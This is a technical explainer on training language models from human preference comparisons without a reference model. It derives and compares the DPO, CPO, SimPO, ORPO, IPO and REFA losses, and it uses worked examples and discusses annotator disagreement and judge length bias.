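# Training language models on human preferences without a reference model when annotators disagree

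## How language models are trained on human comparisons

Reference-free preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, or score each response on a scale, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they preferred. Many preference-learning methods compare the model throughout training with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Reference-free methods compute the training loss using only the model being trained.

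Methods that train without a reference model are usually compared with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) still describe it as the de facto standard for training on a fixed collection of preference pairs in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. The labels pose a problem for both kinds of method, because two people who read the same pair of responses often choose differently, sometimes because they want different things and sometimes because one of them made a mistake. The basic DPO loss treats every label alike.

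### The probability of a whole response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Since the product of hundreds of small numbers is awkward to handle, everyone works with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

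log π(y | x) = log π(t₁ | x) + log π(t₂ | x, t₁) + log π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, y the response and t₁, t₂, … its tokens. The symbol π stands for the model as a probability distribution over responses, which researchers call the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.41 (logarithms are natural throughout). A response of forty tokens, each with probability 0.37, has a log-probability of about −40. An extra token can never raise the log-probability, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

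A pretrained language model continues text in the style of the web pages it was trained on, so it may not answer a question it is given. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in fixing this. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to response y given prompt x. To build InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 in this way on roughly 13,000 prompts.

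Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only gives the model examples to imitate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) identifies two resulting weaknesses. The loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones.

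### Comparisons and ratings

People often find it easier to judge a response than to write one, and they can judge bad responses as well as good ones. The most common form of judgement is the pairwise label, where an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The better response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by having annotators rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each task yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

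The other form is the graded rating. Ouyang and colleagues also asked annotators for an overall quality score from 1 to 7, but they used those scores to evaluate finished models and trained on the comparisons. A rating places each response on a scale, whereas "A is better than B" can be true of two excellent responses or two useless ones. However, ratings require annotators to use the scale consistently, both across items and with one another.

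Both forms give noisy data. Ouyang and colleagues screened their annotators, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, but the annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report 72% agreement for comparisons of summaries, where choosing at random would give 50%, and attribute much of the noise to the comparisons being difficult and subjective. When they took the most common answer from three annotators, agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%. But they mostly collected one label per pair so they could cover more pairs. That is a sensible use of a budget, but it leaves no way to tell which pairs annotators would have disagreed on.

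### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, one needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses to the chance that an annotator picks one over the other. Nearly all the methods here use the rule that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that response a beats response b at

p(a beats b | x) = exp r(x, a) / ( exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b) ).

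Dividing the top and bottom by exp r(x, a) gives

p(a beats b | x) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) ) ) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The two rewards now appear only as a difference. A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same labels as rewards of 102 and 101, or of −7 and −8.

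Ouyang and colleagues' loss stayed the same when they added a constant to every reward, so they set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions predict the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Under this model, pairwise labels therefore cannot show whether the responses to a given prompt were all good or all bad, however many labels are collected.

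The rule also assumes that a single reward function underlies all the labels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) rejects this assumption for a population with varied tastes.

### The KL penalty

Before DPO, the standard procedure was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first trains a second network, the reward model, to score each response with a single number. For each labelled pair, the loss is −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. This loss is small when y⁺ scores well above y⁻. Next, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy to produce higher-scoring responses.

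Left to itself, the last step goes wrong. The reward model is only reliable on text resembling what it was trained on, and a policy that drifts far enough will find strange text with a high score. The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of

log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x),

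where π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model with its weights frozen. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with β setting the price of drift. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model has seen. Their runs also show how strongly β matters. With the same starting model and the same reward model, coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 left the policy at divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 from where it began. Halving the price bought five times the drift.

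RLHF takes a lot of computation. Stiennon and colleagues ran a policy, a reward model and a value network, all the same size, alongside the frozen supervised model. The value network predicted future reward for PPO, and the policy had to generate new text throughout training.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found that the same objective leads to a loss computed directly from the labelled pairs, without a reward model or any text generation during training.

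Fix a prompt x and suppose that the reward function is known. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the normalising term, the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) over every possible response y, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

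Now put this expression for r into the penalised objective. The reference terms cancel, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never above zero, and equals zero only when π equals π_opt. So π_opt is the best policy under the KL penalty. It takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies a response's weight by e ≈ 2.72 for every β of extra reward.

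As a recipe this is useless, because nobody can sum over all possible responses to obtain Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log( π_opt(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π_opt(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ).

Everything on the right is a log-probability that a language model can supply. The last step is to replace the unknown π_opt with the policy π in training, apply σ to get the modelled probability of the observed label, and minimise its negative logarithm:

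L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ),

averaged over all labelled pairs. The KL penalty has disappeared as a separate term. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, it now acts implicitly, through the presence of π_ref.

The quantity β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), called the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score and is computed from the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality, because for any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, some policy has an implicit reward that predicts the same preferences.

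Yuan and colleagues write the loss in a way that is easier to use by hand. Call the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one the log-likelihood gap. Then the DPO loss is −log σ( β × (policy gap − reference gap) ). Take one pair with these log-probabilities:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | −40 | −45 | 5 |
| Reference model | −42 | −44 | 2 |
| Difference | 2 | −1 | 3 |

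The relative gap is 3. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 for the chosen response and −0.1 for the rejected one. The modelled probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response is therefore σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 ≈ 0.554. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the relative gap is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The loss on this pair has fallen a little since then.

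Each gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The strength of the update is proportional to σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.426, the probability the model still gives to the rejected response being the better one. If the relative gap grew to 30, this factor would fall to 0.047 and the pair would have little effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

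The loss depends on the policy only through the gap. If the policy's log-probabilities had been −60 and −65, the loss would still be 0.554, even though each response would have become nearly 500 million times less likely. Some methods drop the reference gap from the formula, which would leave a gap of 5 for this pair.

### UltraFeedback and Reddit TL;DR

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two datasets, and they differ in who did the judging.

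Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to label the *UltraFeedback* dataset. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four responses to an instruction in one prompt, to keep the scores consistent, and had to give its reasons. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each response. To make a training pair, researchers label the higher-scoring response as the chosen one.

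To test how well GPT-4's scores match people's judgements, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from other test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. The students could also declare a tie, which puts chance agreement at 33%, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 72% for summaries. GPT-4 matched the students' majority vote more often, at 68.6%. It is a fair stand-in for the average annotator, but its scores are poorly suited to studying disagreement because they all come from a single judge.

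Reddit TL;DR, named after the internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", comes from a corpus of about three million Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. Stiennon and colleagues filtered the corpus down to 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships, and collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. Annotators answered on a nine-point scale, from confident in one summary to confident in the other. The scale records which summary the annotator preferred and how sure they were, but not how good either summary is, since an annotator can be certain that a bad summary is better than a worse one. Stiennon and colleagues also collected seven-point quality ratings, but as part of their evaluation.

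In *DPL*, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) train their reference-free method, Diverse Preference Learning, on UltraFeedback and TL;DR. For UltraFeedback, they use GPT-4 scores, which run from 1 to 10 in the cleaned version they use. They have no such scores for TL;DR, so they use the annotators' confidence instead.

### Win rates from a language-model judge

The standard measure of whether training improved a model is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed baseline response. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the judge is usually another language model. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 on TL;DR, with the human-written summaries as the baseline, and reported win rates of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO at its best setting. More recently, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini for the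 same kind of test.

A win rate depends on the judge and on the judge's instructions. Rafailov and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries with PPO's. People preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary was better, and 54% when the prompt also asked which was more concise. Under the first prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Cui and colleagues found a similar spread between judges. On the same 266 pairs, their model's average win rate was 67.3% with GPT-4 as judge, 76.1% with Claude 3 Sonnet and 64.3% by the majority vote of three people.

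Length is the best-documented of these biases. In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, a model responds to 805 instructions. For each response, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that it beats the response from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model against itself, which gives a win rate of 50% by construction, and then changed only the instruction about style. The model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

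Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then set the length term to zero and recompute the average. The baseline model's score then ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction works less well for some other models, such as Claude 2.1, whose score ranged from 9.2% to 24.4% before it and still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3% after it. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on votes by human users, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although with so few models the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

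The length-controlled rate is the better measure for comparing training methods. When Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the public leaderboard, the models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with the suspicion that such models had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers. The corrected score still reflects other biases, possibly including one toward lists. A model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval also learns from GPT-4's scores and is then judged by a closely related model, so picking up any bias the two share will count as an improvement.

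## What replaces the reference model

A training method is reference-free when its loss depends only on the labelled data and the probabilities that the policy currently gives to the responses. Training still starts from some model, usually an SFT model, but that model affects the result only by setting the initial weights. Precomputing the reference model's log-probabilities saves memory but does not make DPO reference-free, because the loss still uses them.

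The term "reference-free" is easy to confuse with "reward-free", which means having no separate reward model. DPO is reward-free but still needs a reference model. "Reference-free" also has a different meaning in machine translation, where it describes a metric that scores a translation without comparing it to one written by a person.

Most of the ideas come from three 2024 methods: Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). All three replace the reference gap in the loss with something else. The pair from the DPO example, with log-probabilities of −40 and −45, shows how the methods differ if the chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 30.

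### A uniform reference model

Suppose the reference model gives every possible response the same probability. The reference gap is then zero for every pair, and the DPO loss becomes

−log σ( β log π(y⁺ | x) − β log π(y⁻ | x) ).

The implicit reward is now β log π(y | x), the raw log-likelihood times a constant. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) used the resulting loss in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* to improve a 13-billion-parameter translation model. For the example pair, the gap in log-likelihood is 5. With β = 0.1, the modelled probability of the label is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62 and the loss is 0.474, compared with 0.554 under DPO.

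"Uniform" has to mean uniform over whole responses. A model that picked each next token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would give the 20-token response a log-probability of about −207 and the 30-token response about −311, so the reference gap would be 104 instead of 0. For the reference terms to cancel, every response must be equally likely, so that a page of gibberish has the same probability as the word "yes". Responses must also have a maximum length, since no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many strings.

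Xu and colleagues justify the substitution with a theorem. They assume the reference model is an ideal policy that exactly matches the distribution of the preferred data, which makes it the target of training rather than the starting point. The loss with the uniform reference is then, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss. *InPars+* (2025), which applies CPO to information retrieval, also describes the method as minimising an upper bound.

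The bound is weaker than it sounds. Write g for β times the policy gap and c for β times the reference gap. The DPO loss is log(1 + exp(c − g)), and the uniform loss is log(1 + exp(−g)). When c is positive, the DPO loss is at most c plus the uniform loss. When c is negative, the DPO loss is the smaller of the two. Since c does not depend on the policy, a bound of this kind holds for any fixed reference model, good or bad. It does not show that the two losses are minimized by similar policies.

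### The added fine-tuning term

Like the DPO loss, this one does not change when both log-probabilities fall together. CPO therefore adds a second term, the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response:

L_CPO = −log σ( β log π(y⁺ | x) − β log π(y⁻ | x) ) − log π(y⁺ | x).

Xu and colleagues require the policy to stay within a small KL divergence of the preferred data, and show that this constraint reduces to the fine-tuning term. The term ties the policy to a set of good responses instead of a frozen model. If the log-probabilities of the example pair dropped to −60 and −65, the preference term would stay at 0.474, but the fine-tuning term would rise from 40 to 60.

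In the loss as written, the fine-tuning term also contributes most of the gradient that raises the chosen response's log-probability. A small increase in that log-probability lowers the fine-tuning term by the same amount, but lowers the preference term by only β × σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.038 times as much. Averaging the fine-tuning term over the 20 tokens would reduce its factor from 1 to 0.05, close to that of the preference term. Comparing CPO results therefore requires knowing which version was run.

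Translation quality fell when Xu and colleagues trained with either of CPO's two terms alone. Adding the fine-tuning term to DPO significantly improved its results too. So some of CPO's lead over plain DPO in their experiments comes from the fine-tuning term, which works just as well with a reference model, rather than from dropping the reference model.

### The same reward from an entropy bonus

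Çağatan and Akgün reach the reference-free reward by another route, which runs parallel to the derivation of DPO. They start from reward maximisation, but replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y | x) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero if the policy always produces the same response, and grows as the policy spreads its probability over more of them. The objective is

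average reward + β × H(π),

which equals the average of r(x, y) − β log π(y | x). Now define

π_opt(y | x) = exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses. Substituting for r turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt), which is largest when π equals π_opt. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log π_opt(y | x) + β log Z(x).

The Z(x) term cancels as it did for DPO, leaving β log π(y⁺ | x) − β log π(y⁻ | x), the same expression that the uniform reference produced.

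The two routes agree because, with N possible responses, the policy's KL divergence from the uniform distribution is log N − H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy. Since log N is constant, penalizing this divergence is the same as rewarding entropy.

The derivation also shows that, under the KL penalty, two responses with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. The entropy bonus instead makes them equally likely, even if one is fluent and the other garbled. In the example, the reference model made the chosen response e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. If the two had equal rewards, the ideal DPO policy would preserve that ratio, while the ideal reference-free policy would set it to 1. Without a reference model, the policy keeps the starting model's information about which text is plausible only if the reward supplies it or training stops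 before it is lost.

### Length normalisation

SimPO, the method that Çağatan and Akgün set out to explain, does not use the reward they derive. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, written |y|, and subtract a constant m:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − m ).

For the example pair, the division reverses the order:

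| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −40 | −45 | 5 |
| Tokens | 20 | 30 | |
| Average per token | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| SimPO reward (β = 2) | −4.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With m = 0.5, the argument of σ is −1.5, which gives 0.18 and a loss of 1.70. The raw log-likelihood favours the chosen response by a wide margin, but SimPO treats the pair as badly misranked and updates the policy strongly. SimPO's β is 2 and DPO's is 0.1, but both methods give the chosen response's log-probability a weight of 0.1 here, because SimPO divides by the response's length of 20 tokens.

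Meng and colleagues give two reasons for dividing by length. One is that it reduces length bias. Without the division, when the chosen response is longer, training has to inflate the probabilities of its tokens to raise its total log-probability above the rejected response's. When they removed the division, the model produced long and repetitive text. On held-out data, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without the division and 0.34 with it. For DPO it was 0.59, although DPO's formula has no length term. The reference model's log-probabilities also fall with length, so subtracting them removes part of the bias.

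The other reason is a supposed mismatch between DPO's reward and the way models generate text. Meng and colleagues argue that average log-likelihood approximately guides generation, and report that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen response still had the lower average. The example is such a pair. But the average guides generation only in procedures that rank candidates by it, such as some versions of beam search. A model that samples its text produces each response with its full probability, so in the example it would produce the chosen response e⁵ ≈ 148 times as often as the rejected one. The repetitive text is a stronger reason for length normalisation.

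The entropy derivation does not produce the division by length, which Çağatan and Akgün call a post-hoc empirical modification. One could move the division into the objective by weighting each response's contribution to the entropy by 1/|y|, but that weighting would be just as much a choice as the division. The reward would then be the SimPO reward plus a small correction of β/|y|, which is 0.10 and 0.07 for the two responses here.

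### The target margin

The target margin, m, is also added by hand. The SimPO loss would otherwise be 0.693 (the loss at even odds) when the two rewards are equal, but with the margin it falls to that value only when the chosen response's reward is higher by m. For β = 2 and m = 0.5, the chosen response's average log-probability must be 0.25 higher, which makes its typical token probability about 28% higher.

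Meng and colleagues recommend a margin m between 0.5 and 1.5. As they raised m, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell, and the chosen responses became less likely. Setting m to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate less than removing length normalisation did. In one setup, the rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8% without the margin and to 11.9% without length normalisation. In another, it fell from 32.1% to 30.9% and 19.1% respectively.

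SimPO borrows its margin, m, from classification and compares it to home advantage, a similar quantity in the Bradley–Terry literature. The analogy is loose, because everyone knows before a football match which team is at home, whereas SimPO always gives the advantage to the rejected response, which is known only from the label. As a result, the loss no longer describes a probability distribution over labels. If two responses have equal rewards and m = 0.5, the formula gives each a 38% chance of beating the other, so the probabilities add up to only 76%.

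Çağatan and Akgün interpret the margin as a fixed substitute for the reference gap. Inside σ, DPO subtracts β times the reference gap, which is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the example pair and varies from pair to pair, while SimPO subtracts the same m for every pair. To see how much a fixed margin loses, they recorded reference gaps while training a small model with DPO on TL;DR and found that the gaps stayed within a fairly narrow range. However, they plotted batch averages, which can stay nearly constant even when individual pairs vary a great deal. They acknowledge that a fixed margin cannot adapt to each example as the reference gap can.

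### The odds ratio

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) developed ORPO after observing a problem with supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose too, and sometimes overtook those of the chosen ones, because the model had learned the general style that chosen and rejected responses share. ORPO adds a small penalty to fine-tuning so that a single training stage can teach the model both to imitate the chosen responses and to favor them over the rejected ones.

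Let p̄(y) be the exponential of the average log-probability per token. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. ORPO defines the odds of a response as p̄/(1 − p̄) and minimises

L_ORPO = −log p̄(y⁺) − λ log σ( log( odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻) ) ).

The first term is the SFT loss per token, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Hong and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models. With the penalty at λ = 1, the rejected responses became less likely during training, while the likelihood of the chosen ones rose about as much as under plain fine-tuning.

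In the example, p̄ is e⁻² ≈ 0.135 for the chosen response and e⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 0.223 for the rejected one. The odds are 0.157 and 0.287, and the log odds ratio is −0.61. This is about a fifth larger in magnitude than the difference of averages, which was −0.5.

Using odds instead of probabilities would make almost no difference if ORPO used whole-response probabilities. The log of the odds is log p − log(1 − p), and the second term is negligible when p is tiny. The chosen response as a whole has probability e⁻⁴⁰, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so switching to odds changes its logarithm only in the eighteenth decimal place. The log odds ratio of the pair would be 5, the same as the difference in log probabilities. ORPO's odds therefore differ noticeably from probabilities only because it averages over tokens first. Hong and colleagues' explanation that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate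 the response than not would be true only of odds computed from the whole-response probability.

Using odds instead of probabilities widens the gap between two responses most when the model is already confident. If the typical token probability is 0.9 in one response and 0.8 in the other, the log ratio is 0.12 and the log odds ratio is 0.81. Hong and colleagues prefer odds for this wider spread, arguing that the same loss then needs a less extreme contrast between the responses, so fine-tuning suppresses the rejected one less harshly. They illustrate the spread with 50,000 pairs of probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, although a language model's probabilities are not distributed that way, and support their argument with an ablation. They mistakenly say that a factor of 1/(1 − p̄) in the gradient amplifies updates where the likelihood is low, but the factor is close to 1 there and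 grows as p̄ approaches 1.

The four losses therefore give different verdicts on the same pair:

| Method | Argument of σ | σ | Fine-tuning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (β = 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.57 | no |
| CPO (β = 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.62 | yes |
| SimPO (β = 2, m = 0.5) | −1.5 | 0.18 | no |
| ORPO | −0.61 | 0.35 | yes |

### Why the best gap can be infinite

These losses share a weakness that *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identified in DPO. It concerns a pair that annotators always label the same way, and the argument has five steps.

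1. Every label in the data for this pair favours the same response, so the observed preference is 1.
2. The Bradley–Terry probability of that label approaches 1 as the reward gap grows but never reaches it, so a larger gap always fits the labels better, and the best-fitting gap is infinite.
3. The best policy under the KL penalty satisfies π(y⁻)/π(y⁺) = ( π_ref(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁺) ) × exp( −(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))/β ).
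4. As the reward gap goes to infinity, the exponential goes to zero, whatever the value of β.
5. The probability of the chosen response cannot exceed 1, so the probability of the rejected response must go to zero.

The coefficient β is meant to set the penalty for drifting from the reference model, but for such a pair it does not affect the final policy. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) follows the same steps and also concludes that the policy overfits regardless of the KL factor.

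People rarely all prefer the same response, but the labels for a pair often agree because there are so few of them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair for which 80% of people prefer one response. The correct reward gap is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favour the majority's choice, in which case the best-fitting gap is infinite. With only one label per pair, as in most datasets, the data for each pair are always unanimous.

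The argument is about the minimum of the loss, but training may stop far short of it. The updates shrink as the reward gap widens. In an idealised model with one adjustable gap, ten times as many updates add only about 2.3 to a gap that is already large. The argument also assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted freely, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every response, and conflicting labels on similar pairs limit each other's effect. The loss itself sets no limit on the gap, and only experiments can show how much protection these factors give in practice.

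RLHF is less prone to this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model, which in practice underfits such labels and returns finite rewards, so β still matters. DPO does not train a separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

Their own remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

L_IPO = ( policy gap − reference gap − 1/(2β) )².

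With β = 0.1, the loss is smallest when the policy gap exceeds the reference gap by 5. In the example pair it exceeds it by 3, so training widens the policy gap, but past 5 the loss rises again and training narrows it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) draws the same contrast between the squared loss, which keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near the reference model's, and the DPO loss, whose minimiser does not. However, *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that the squared loss gives every pair the same target, which pushes hard on pairs whose true difference is small and holds back those whose true difference is large.

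Without a reference model, Step 3 loses its first factor, and the ratio of probabilities becomes exp( −(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))/β ), which has the same limit. The reference gap was a finite number subtracted from a quantity that grows without bound, so removing it takes away no protection against this failure.

SimPO's target margin m does not limit the reward gap, because it is finite and the loss keeps falling once the gap exceeds it. The loss is 0.693 when the gap equals m, 0.007 when the gap is m + 5, and lower still beyond that, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at its target. Length normalisation only changes the scale of the rewards. A SimPO reward is β times an average log-probability, so it can never be above zero, and the gap can grow without limit only if the rejected response's average falls without limit. This happens if the probability of even one token in that response approaches zero.

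The fine-tuning terms in CPO and ORPO prevent the chosen response's probability from falling along with the rejected one's. But they too allow the rejected response's probability to fall to zero, because they are smallest when the chosen response has probability 1 and every other response has probability 0. SimPO has no such term, so if the average log-probabilities in the example fell from −2.0 and −1.5 to −3.0 and −2.5, its loss would stay at 1.70.

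A reference-free method cannot use IPO's remedy in its original form. It could use a squared loss to push the policy toward a fixed gap, but that would not keep the policy near the model it started from. Even with a reference model, the constraint is only partial. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO and IPO tie only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities to the reference model, so each probability can still move far from its starting value.

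### Many responses to one prompt

UltraFeedback has four scored responses to each prompt, and a pairwise loss uses two of them. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, extend the reference-free loss to the whole set. They call a response chosen if its score is above the average for that prompt, and rejected otherwise. Each response gets s(y), which is β times its average log-probability per token, and the loss is

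−log( A / (A + cB) ),

where A is the sum of exp s(y) over the chosen responses, B is the same sum over the rejected ones, and c is a positive constant that sets the weight of the rejected set. With one response on each side, this equals −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) − log c ), which is SimPO with a margin of log c. A margin of 0.5 corresponds to c ≈ 1.65.

Because the loss sums over the chosen responses before taking the logarithm, they do not compete with one another, and one very likely chosen response can make the loss small even if the others are unlikely. Splitting at the average score can cause good responses to be rejected. If four responses score 5, 5, 5 and 4, for example, the last one counts as rejected. A weighted variant reduces this problem by adjusting each s(y) in proportion to the response's distance from the average score.

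Gupta and colleagues prove that their loss reaches its minimum only as the probabilities of all rejected responses approach zero. They present this as an advantage over methods that match a target distribution, which leave poor responses with some probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard the same limit as overfitting. Pushing these probabilities toward zero is harmless if the rejected responses are bad, but not if they are good answers that lost to better ones, or if the scores are wrong.

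REFA also addresses a side effect of length normalisation. On UltraFeedback, Gupta and colleagues found that the average log-probability per token tends to rise with a response's length, since later tokens are easier to predict from the text before them. They argue that a model trained to lower this average for rejected responses can therefore do so by learning to cut poor answers short, without learning what is wrong with them. The labelled responses have fixed lengths, so training could have this effect only by changing the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which ends a response.

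Their correction adds a penalty on that token. For each response, the penalty is the probability of stopping at the response's actual end, multiplied by how many tokens shorter the response is than the longest one to the same prompt. It applies to both chosen and rejected responses. In the example pair, the rejected response is longer and incurs no penalty. The chosen response is penalized because it is 10 tokens shorter, so the correction makes the model less likely to stop where the chosen response ends.

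## Baseline desirability, or how good a response is on its own

Baseline desirability is how good a response is on its own, regardless of what an annotator compared it with. The term comes from Nath and colleagues, who want a model to learn both this and how much better one response is than another. Suppose GPT-4 rates the two responses to one prompt 9 and 8, and the two responses to another prompt 3 and 2. The first prompt has two good answers and the second two bad ones, but pairwise labels record only that the higher-rated response won each time.

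### Why comparisons cannot supply it

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same number to every reward for a prompt changes none of its predictions. If the ratings above were rewards, the predicted probability of preferring the higher-rated response would be σ(1) ≈ 0.73 for both pairs. The added number can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within prompts cannot show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the worst answer to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing reward models on held-out comparisons and not reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

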